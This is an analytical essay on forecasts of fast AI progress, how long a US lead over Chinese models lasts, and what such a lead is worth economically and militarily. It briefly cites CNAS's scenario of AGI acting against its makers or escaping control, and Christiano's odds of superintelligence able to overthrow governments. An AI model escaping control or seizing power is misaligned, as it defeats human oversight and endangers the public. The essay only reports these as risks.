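The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called AI 2027, makes the most detailed case that AI will advance quickly. Its main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones without AI. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably reach this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down a lot.

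The group estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending reports of how much AI helps researchers gives mid-2028. The group's simulation gives February 2027, counting only the runs that match METR's finding.

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. The simulation had also just failed a test, since even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026. The new estimate therefore comes from a small and unusual set of its runs. But the simulation failed because it underestimated the speed-up, so its failure is little reason to expect a plateau.

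Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, he explained why he had changed his mind (Patel, 2026). Critics point out that AI proves theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that this limitation matters less in AI research, where a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new recipe makes a better model, and persistence and wide knowledge help a great deal. The comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect, because a laboratory may need an expensive training run to find out whether an idea works at full scale, whereas a computer can check a proof at very little cost.

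Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence for a "software-only singularity" is too weak to justify high confidence in it. In this scenario, AIs use a fixed pool of compute and data so much more efficiently that they fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil made this argument in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, published by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

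| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027; 35–65 percent chance before 2028 of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research |
| Patel | AI equal to the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to the best experts in every field by 2030 | AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does well |
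| Erdil | 10–20 percent chance of a software-only singularity within three years; full automation by 2040 as a median | Too little evidence that better software can keep the loop going on fixed compute and data |

The dates exaggerate the disagreement, since 2027 refers to AI research and 2040 to full automation. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 are easier to compare. Erdil puts it at up to about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. They disagree about the odds, but neither dismisses superintelligence. The estimate of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, falls between theirs but covers a shorter period. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows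 down.

These forecasts can change in less time than a government takes to build a data centre. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident. The large revision came less than three months later.

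### What a record of underestimates licenses

AI has recently advanced faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public did worst, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that anyone who had read the executives' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

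Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still too cautious. Todd expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. The largest error concerned open mathematical problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, roughly 28 years after AI did it.

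This is a good reason to distrust anyone who confidently says AI is decades away from some well-defined task. It is also a reason to give more weight to forecasters who extended the faster trend that began in 2024, since Todd's early forecasts were wrong partly because Todd assumed progress might return to its older pace.

But past underestimates don't show that the boldest forecast is now right. Scores in mathematics and coding rose together as AI progress accelerated, so the misses are closer to one big surprise than to several independent ones. Forecasters also learn, and Todd reports correcting the main mistakes by the end of 2025 and doing better afterwards. If everyone has now made the same correction, the next forecasts could be too high or too low.

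People have overestimated AI progress before. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reviewed arguments for very fast progress that year. According to those arguments, AI might by then succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a person eight hours, but it could not. Progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than its historical rate, which was less than some had thought plausible.

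Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. If a finance ministry moved all its forecasts forward because AI had beaten expectations in mathematics, it would be changing economic forecasts that had been accurate so far.

### Three doctrines and the strategies they support

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts experts by how capable they think AI will become and whether they think people can control it. Experts who hold the dominance doctrine predict that whoever first builds superintelligence will control it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Those who hold the extinction doctrine largely agree about how far and how fast AI will advance, but predict that humanity will lose control of it. Those who hold the replacement doctrine predict that AI will do much or even nearly all of people's work, but will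 neither give one country the power to prevail over the rest nor wipe out humanity.

Someone who accepts the dominance doctrine has reason to prioritize speed and secrecy, and to consider stopping rival projects by force. Under the extinction doctrine, winning the race has no value, and the sensible goal is to stop every country from building superintelligence. The replacement doctrine supports adoption, exports and help for workers who lose their jobs, which are much closer to ordinary economic policy.

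People can agree on a forecast of rapid progress and still disagree about strategy. Lifland and colleagues expect automated AI research very soon and conclude that the industry should pause and governments should negotiate an agreement. Someone who favors seeking dominance could accept every number in their forecast and decide to race harder.

People can move between these doctrines, and governments can mix them. The paper cites Dario Amodei several times as a source for the dominance doctrine, but he has since called for slower development because of the risks. The White House promises dominance, but a government that fully believed in that doctrine would be unlikely to license the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese companies. The sales make more sense if the government sees AI as a valuable industry in which the United States would like to keep its customers.

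Besides fast progress, the dominance doctrine assumes that once AI automates research, the leader's advantage will grow until nobody can catch up. That assumption would fail if a rival could copy the leader's work. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

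## How long a lead lasts

A rival can end a lead abruptly by stealing a training recipe, but most leads end in more ordinary ways. A follower can read published research, hire people who did the work, train its own models on the outputs of the leader's, download models that others release, or make the same discovery independently. How long a lead lasts depends on how quickly the follower can catch up in these ways and on what it can't copy.

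### How followers catch up

Published research is the cheapest way to catch up, because readers don't have to run the failed experiments themselves. It has become less useful at the frontier. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, lists the most capable models among the least transparent.

Secrecy protects a laboratory less once its product shows that an idea works. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but it did not explain how it had trained them. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek's R1 caught up 130 days later. DeepSeek probably had to work out much of the method independently, though it already knew that the approach was worth pursuing. It then published its technique, so other laboratories did not have to rediscover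 it.

People who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent in seven years, according to AI Index figures reported by crypto.news (2026). Some of those who stay away will work for Chinese laboratories, though nobody has shown how many.

The effect of distillation is in dispute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of these operations "very mixed". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, gives a reason: distilled answers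 mainly give training a good start, and the larger gains come later, when the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. It suggests that Chinese laboratories distil because it is much cheaper than paying human experts to write the same data. If so, blocking distillation would raise their costs more than it would slow them down.

The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that models built by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Both could be right about different models, because a laboratory can keep training a model after distillation.

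Stealing weights is faster than distilling, since the thief gets a finished model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fit on a portable hard drive. But the thief would still need chips to run the model and would not have learned how to build its successor, so the theft would close the gap only until the leader's next model. A stolen training recipe would help for longer.

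Followers can also build on one another's work. Chinese researchers told the newsletter AI Proem that DeepSeek releases a strong base model and other laboratories close the remaining gap with further training. The newsletter's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* infers that China's chances of a breakthrough, as opposed to catching up, depend disproportionately on DeepSeek.

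Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes a similar distinction for any laboratory short of compute. Replicating rivals' innovations and training on their models' outputs mainly help it keep up, and only new ideas of its own give it a chance to overtake the frontier. A country that relies on fast-following, reaching a rival's level soon after the rival does, can therefore keep the rival's lead short for years without ever taking the lead itself.

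### What holds followers back

The American advantage in compute, which the chip controls help to preserve, lets American laboratories run more experiments. It would still matter if Chinese models became equally good, because a country with fewer and slower chips can run fewer copies of a model. China could therefore match the quality of American AI well before it matched the amount of work American AI does.

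Engineering experience is harder to see from outside, but a model's efficiency offers one clue. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but that K3 is probably almost twice as large and generally reasons less efficiently. Moonshot may have needed more compute to reach a similar result, which is a handicap for a company that has less of it.

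Data from users could become a further advantage for the leader. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training directly on user feedback as an area where closed laboratories could pull ahead. A firm that downloads an open-weight model usually runs it on servers the developer can't see, so the developer doesn't learn where the model fails. Chinese laboratories have gained many foreign users by releasing open-weight models, but probably little data from them. Xu's *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (2026), written after visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, calls China's supposed data advantage at the frontier a myth.

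### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index that accounts for their difficulty. For each day, it measures the gap as the time since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. It found that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and ranged from four to 14 months.

For January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because most leading Chinese models are open. The average gap was four months, three months shorter than in the first study. The second study used a looser rule, under which an open model has caught up unless the closed one is significantly better, so the difference does not show that China gained three months. A stricter rule gives six months. Epoch's earlier comparison of open and closed models found a gap of three months, so on that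 measure the gap had grown slightly.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI used a statistical model in which an AI's chance of completing a task depends on the difference between the AI's ability and the task's difficulty. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it looked about as good as models that were two months old.

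CAISI has a mandate to advance American leadership in AI, and a large gap suits that mandate. But it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and its scores show that the difference comes from unpublished tests. DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent on a well-known mathematics test, against 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44 percent against 78 on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating programs into other programming languages. Developers can train toward public tests, and sometimes the questions leak into the training data. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones.

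Stanford's AI Index claims that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", based on scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 2.7 percent. That percentage means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the difference to 1.6 percent without changing any votes. If Arena's scores work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Many votes concern everyday requests that both models handle well, and Stanford HAI cites evidence that companies adapt their models to the site.

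In a later measurement, on 3 December 2026, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well as an open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap widened because it grows by a day every day until the next release, not because Moonshot had become slower. An estimate made just after a big Chinese release will therefore look much better for China than one made just before.

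### Why the estimates disagree

Even for a single model, the choice of benchmark can change the estimated lead several-fold. The table also includes a figure from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks open models on Artificial Analysis's older Intelligence Index.

| Chinese model | Benchmarks | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | about 2 |
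| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's selection | about 8 |
| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Progress Index (Raschka) | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch's index, preliminary (scaling01) | 5 |

Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported on 18 July that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing tests of building web pages. Five days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was still well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, which the best American models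 did about 20 times. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar gap for Zhipu's later GLM-5.3. A government worried about cyberattacks should give more weight to the hacking results than to the web page tests.

Cost also matters, but most comparisons let each model use a lot of computation on each question. On five of seven benchmarks, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. A company with a fixed budget and fairly easy tasks might therefore see no American lead.

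Public release dates can also understate the lead. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April, with access for a limited group of users, and released Fable 5, which is about as capable, on 9 June. Measuring only public models would date that level of ability to June, three and a half months after Anthropic's staff had access to it. Chinese laboratories also have models before release, so the true gap isn't simply three and a half months longer. scaling01 guesses that more thorough American safety testing adds about a month.

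Most of these figures measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. A government that wants to use its lead, say to repair software, needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level in late December, 8.6 months after the announcement. That looks too slow, because on Raschka's index Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by 4 November, less than seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 caught up in hacking after only about five months.

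The best Chinese models seem to be two to eight months behind in general ability. The higher estimates come from tests that developers couldn't prepare for, so I would give them more weight.

 

### From months to capability

A lead of a given length is worth more when progress is faster, as the earlier example with doubling times showed. The same calculation works for effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a leader *L* months ahead has *g*^(*L*/12) times as much as the follower. The growth rates below are illustrative.

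| Growth in a year | 3-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.9 times | 3 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.8 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 3.2 times | 15 times | 100 times |

If growth speeds up from threefold to tenfold a year, a constant seven-month lead gives a country twice the advantage. At hundredfold growth a year, a three-month lead is worth almost as much as a seven-month lead at tenfold growth.

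Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared that September, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Seven months of progress is about 8 points at the faster pace, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and 3.5 points at the slower pace.

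A ratio of effective compute doesn't translate directly into usefulness. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes a person. It estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind, which means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about seven hours. That lead makes little difference for a job that takes a person an afternoon, but it might matter a lot for a ten-hour job.

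### Whether a lead compounds

Followers can also use AI to do AI research, which is a reason to doubt the dominance doctrine's assumption that self-improvement will make a lead permanent. According to CNAS (2026), MiniMax says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. Kimi K3, which any laboratory can download, matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes chips run experiments efficiently.

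We can test both claims with the earlier example, in which the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The table shows the month in which each competitor finishes each generation. The first follower starts six months late and works at the leader's speed. The second also starts six months late but takes twice as long as the leader to develop each generation, perhaps because it lacks compute. The third copies each generation three months after the leader finishes it.

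| Generation | Leader | Same speed | Half speed | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 18 | 24 | 42 | 21 |
| 3 | 21 | 27 | 48 | 24 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 28.5 | 51 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 23.25 | 29.25 | 52.5 | 26.25 |

The follower that improves as fast as the leader is always six months behind. Self-improvement makes those six months far more valuable, because when the leader finishes its fifth generation, the follower has only its first. If progress then levels off, the follower reaches the fifth generation six months later and the leader's advantage disappears, unless the leader has used those months to stop the follower from catching up.

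The half-speed follower falls further behind, from 18 months at the first generation to 29 at the fifth. So a lead can lengthen if the leader has a lasting advantage in something research needs, and compute is the most likely candidate. Even then, the follower eventually reaches the ceiling, if there is one.

The copier stays three months behind only as long as it can keep copying. If a laboratory kept its best models for internal use, they would be much harder to distil, though they could still be stolen. The laboratory would also give up user feedback and the revenue that pays for its compute.

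Existing trends don't show which follower China resembles. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, finds that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But scaling01 finds that Anthropic gains 18 points a year on Epoch's index, even without counting Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Zhipu and 14 for Moonshot. At those rates, the gap would slowly widen. Both estimates are based on few models.

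Raschka's figures show no runaway lead so far, since Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64. But METR's evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research dates from October 2026, so a compounding lead would hardly have had time to appear in public models. If one is developing, the gap at release should start to grow with each new Chinese flagship, first on private tests and in the areas most useful for AI research. A steady gap of two or three months would be less reassuring than it sounds, because if progress sped up, those months would cover more generations of AI.

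## What a lead is worth in wealth and military power

Even if a lead of a few months comes to cover several generations of AI, it helps a government only if better models make the country richer or stronger. Anthropic thinks the lead it proposes would be "enormously advantageous" by 2028. But according to *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, no competing government or company has a clear idea of the geopolitical returns its investments will bring. The returns depend on what a country needs besides the model, and on what its rival does in the meantime.

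### How AGI could add to a country's power, or reduce it

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines this question for AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and reasons from the history of the US-China rivalry. Stokes calls this "informed speculation", so the study's conclusions depend on the strength of its arguments.

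The main conclusion is that neither country would automatically become dominant by building AGI. A country would have to use AGI for tasks that bring wealth, power or influence, and AGI would have to do them better or more cheaply than the alternatives. A navy gains little from an AGI that can run a warship if the computing costs more than the crew. Stokes thinks converting AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable. Similarly, in Lohn's account, superior AI may not lead to winnings.

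CNAS lists five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

1. It could raise economic growth and productive capacity, which pay for everything else.
2. It could give one country great influence over the information that people around the world see. CNAS wants Washington to limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries AI that is compatible with democracy.
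3. It could create new military capabilities.
4. It could act against its makers' intentions on a large scale, or escape their control.
5. It could change politics, for instance by dividing a society whose workers have lost their jobs. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the effects.

Because of accidents and unrest, the country that builds AGI first could end up weaker than before.

The study also divides the contest into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it alone, and both have it. Much of the value of a lead comes from what a country can do while it has AGI alone. If China stays two to eight months behind, this phase will be short. It may also be hard to recognise, since AGI could arrive gradually or in secret. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster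 development could make the rivalry more stable by bringing clarity. That seems less likely if neither side can tell which phase it is in.

The country that is behind could try to end its rival's monopoly by force. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's suggestion that the trailing country could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack. If China were ahead, the American options would include bombing its data centres. CNAS recommends running an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

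These proposals fit awkwardly with the study's main conclusion. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could be worth the risk only if AGI would give China something close to dominance, and Stokes says AGI would not automatically do so. An exercise might still be useful if it showed officials how much they would have to know before ordering an attack.

The other, milder recommendations are that Washington balance near-term and long-term bets on AI, keep American resources from aiding Chinese development, talk to China and U.S. allies about AGI, and track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems.

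### Ding's argument from past industrial revolutions

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a broader case against overvaluing invention. He argues that shifts in economic power depended more on who spread a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, through the whole economy than on who dominated the newest industries and collected the early profits. Many historians and strategists assume that a country rises through such dominance.

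In explaining Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, Ding emphasises the spread of iron machinery through many trades rather than cotton, the usual focus. This machinery needed large numbers of mechanics to build and repair it. In the second industrial revolution, Germany dominated the new synthetic dye industry, but the United States became the leading economy as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. It didn't, which Ding attributes to American firms using computers in more industries.

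In each case, Ding credits the winner's ability to train many ordinary engineers, along with the standards and professional links that help them apply a new technology. If AI follows the same pattern, a few months' lead in models will matter much less than decades of adoption. But three revolutions are a small sample, and the countries differed in other ways besides diffusion. The United States, for example, had a huge home market and plentiful resources.

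Similar ideas are popular in China. *American Affairs* suggests that the most influential Chinese view may be one popularised by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, in which breakthroughs by elite researchers give way to "an army of tinkerers" who find uses for them. According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, middle powers such as India and South Korea hope this view is right, because they can adopt AI more easily than overtake the leaders.

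General-purpose technologies have changed military power too. OpenAI gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock that let ships determine their longitude. Its makers designed it for commerce, but it also allowed European navies to reach countries that had been safe from them.

### AI that supplies its own engineers

Ding's pattern might not hold if AI can do the engineers' work. A sufficiently capable AI could study a factory's records, write the control software, train the staff and correct faults, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory to use electric motors. Thousands of copies of the AI could start on the same day. The AI could also improve itself, so the leader might pull further ahead while other countries were still installing the previous version.

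The need for chips, electricity, machinery and regulatory approval would still limit how fast the AI spread. The country that invented it might not benefit most. If a Chinese laboratory released the weights of a similar AI six months later, firms everywhere could use it for the same engineering work, and the countries with the most factories might gain more than the United States.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models when an early economic lead grows and when it fades. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies the technology and the leader runs out of easy places to use it. With plentiful hardware, a lead can grow even without AI that improves itself, provided that

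learning from use × extra use from better AI > rate of copying × rate at which the gap in use closes.

In one of Sytsma's scenarios, both terms on the left are 0.9 and both on the right are 0.2. The left side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the lead grows. In a scenario where AI progress stalls, the left side is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and the right side is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the lead fades.

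Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of three months to two years. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and in about a fifth the two economies converged. A longer head start made an extreme gap more common but hardly changed how often the economies converged. In the model, whether a lead lasts depends on the strength of the feedback, while the length of the head start mainly affects how large the lead becomes.

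The simulations don't show that a hundredfold gap has even odds, because the share of runs that reach one depends on the parameter values Sytsma chose. The self-improvement parameter was drawn evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in roughly five-eighths of the runs, and a positive value guarantees that the economies diverge in the model. Self-improvement was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that firms can rely on it.

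Even with self-improvement, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, but a follower could not safely wait that long to react. Once the leader's income was five times the follower's, even a strong campaign to deny the leader chips and supplies prevented the hundredfold gap in only 12 percent of the cases with self-improvement.

### What American firms have gained so far

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Adoption has been fast by historical standards, since American factories took about four decades after the first central power stations to get half of their mechanical power from electric motors. But most businesses in the country with the best models don't use AI, and the survey figure doesn't measure how much those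 that do rely on it.

Programming is a better test because AI does it so well. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

The two figures could both be right if coding makes up about 36 percent of the work behind a release. When coding is a share *s* of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8), which equals 1.3 when *s* is about 0.36. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval, would be no faster, which would explain why so much extra code produced so few extra releases.

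So far, this supports Ding, but it doesn't refute the objection, which concerns AI that can also do the other 64 percent. If such AI arrives, releases should rise almost as fast as code. Even then, downloads would matter more to national wealth than releases, because people can use only so many apps.

### Cyber operations and codebreaking

AI might add to military power sooner than it adds to wealth. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to give the country that develops it some military advantages. An early advantage is most likely in cyber operations, since an attacker needs no new factories or weapons.

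To give a large advantage, AI would have to find unknown flaws in important systems, write working attacks and move through whole networks undetected. The American bank JPMorganChase warned in May 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos could widen differences in capability "overnight", though the bank also expected China to develop comparable technology.

An attacker still needs a way into the target and detailed knowledge of it. Shutting down a power station at the start of a war requires knowing which controls matter and keeping access to them for months beforehand. The defender can repair flaws, disconnect critical equipment, keep manual backups and retaliate. Using an attack also tends to reveal how it works, so defenders elsewhere can protect themselves.

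This makes a lead last longer in defence than in attack. Suppose the leader finds 1,000 serious flaws in its own software and repairs 900 before the rival has an equally good model. Those repairs keep their value after the rival catches up, but a stockpile of 1,000 attacks on the rival shrinks as soon as the rival can find the flaws they exploit.

Codebreaking offers an even larger advantage, but in a narrower area. A government that secretly broke its rival's encryption could read military orders and diplomatic messages. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The papers presented results found by an internal Claude model, and one described a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems far faster than earlier methods.

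The discovery was remarkable but had little immediate military value. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the new American encryption standards, though the group expects the attack to improve. An attacker would also need a powerful quantum computer and a copy of the encrypted messages. The other three papers supported the security of some lattice systems, so the AI also helped defenders.

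If Anthropic's model had broken the standards completely and the US government had kept the result secret, the advantage could have been enormous, but only until China changed its encryption. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and British codebreakers could not read their messages for about ten months. Even a country that can read all of its enemy's messages needs ships and aircraft to act on what it learns.

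### Intelligence and military planning

Armed forces already use AI to find targets. *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics?* (Lonergan, Weymouth and Godek) describes how Ukraine has used AI in drones, Israel in Gaza and the United States in the war with Iran. American forces reportedly used Claude with a Palantir system to combine intelligence and generate thousands of targeting recommendations. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told senators that China's military also uses AI to increase its combat power. Paparo thought China's military saw value in AI for targeting and for working out an adversary's intentions.

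To give one side a large advantage, AI would have to combine information from many sensors, recognise what matters and propose good plans faster than the enemy can react. It can't do this without the sensors. Godek notes that China leads in data for AI overall, but that the United States has the most intelligence and surveillance satellites. A country with much better satellites could therefore know more about the battlefield than a rival with a slightly better model.

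The armed forces must also be able to act on the information. Suppose AI raises the number of good targets a force finds each day from 100 to 1,000, but officers can check only 300 and the force has missiles for only 150. The tenfold increase in targets then raises the number of strikes by only 50 percent, from 100 to 150. A better model might choose the 150 targets more wisely, but the force could not strike more targets without more missiles.

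Lonergan stresses organisation and skilled people, because units must keep adapting their systems as they learn from the fighting. The government also has to agree terms with the company that owns the model. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. So American laboratories can lead while the American military loses access to one of the best models.

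Even without better AI, the enemy can respond by moving its forces more often, building decoys, jamming communications or planting false data. These measures cost money and slow the enemy's operations, so the leader still gains by forcing the enemy to take them. The leader's advantage is greatest at the start of a war, before the enemy has learned what the AI misses.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

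Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage. As long as a country can retaliate after any attack, even a much stronger rival has to avoid threatening its survival. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani consider whether AI could take this ability away. An attacker might use AI to locate and destroy the other side's nuclear forces, disable their command systems, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI could do any of this reliably enough to end deterrence.

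The attack must be extremely reliable, because a few surviving weapons could destroy the attacker's largest cities. If a country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker destroys each one with independent probability *p*, the chance of destroying them all is *p*^100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.6 percent | 5 |
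| 99 percent | 37 percent | 1 |
| 99.9 percent | 90 percent | 0.1 |

The independence assumption matters because a single sensor breakthrough could expose every launcher at once, or a good decoy could fool the attacker everywhere. But the attacker can't rehearse the strike against a real enemy, so it would have to trust an estimate like 99.9 percent with almost no direct evidence.

After finding a launcher, an attacker also has to track it continuously or keep weapons much closer. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, and in that time a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres. Submarines are even harder to track, because radio waves and light don't travel far through seawater, and AI can pick out a faint signal only if a sensor has recorded it. Lonergan mentions warnings that China is building an AI-powered sensor network to make the ocean "transparent",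 but treats such claims with caution.

A cyberattack on nuclear command systems would not require finding launchers, but it would have to block every valid order, including those sent by backup routes the attacker may not know about. Missile defence requires enough interceptors in the right places as well as good software. The other side can respond by adding warheads or decoys, which may be cheaper than adding interceptors.

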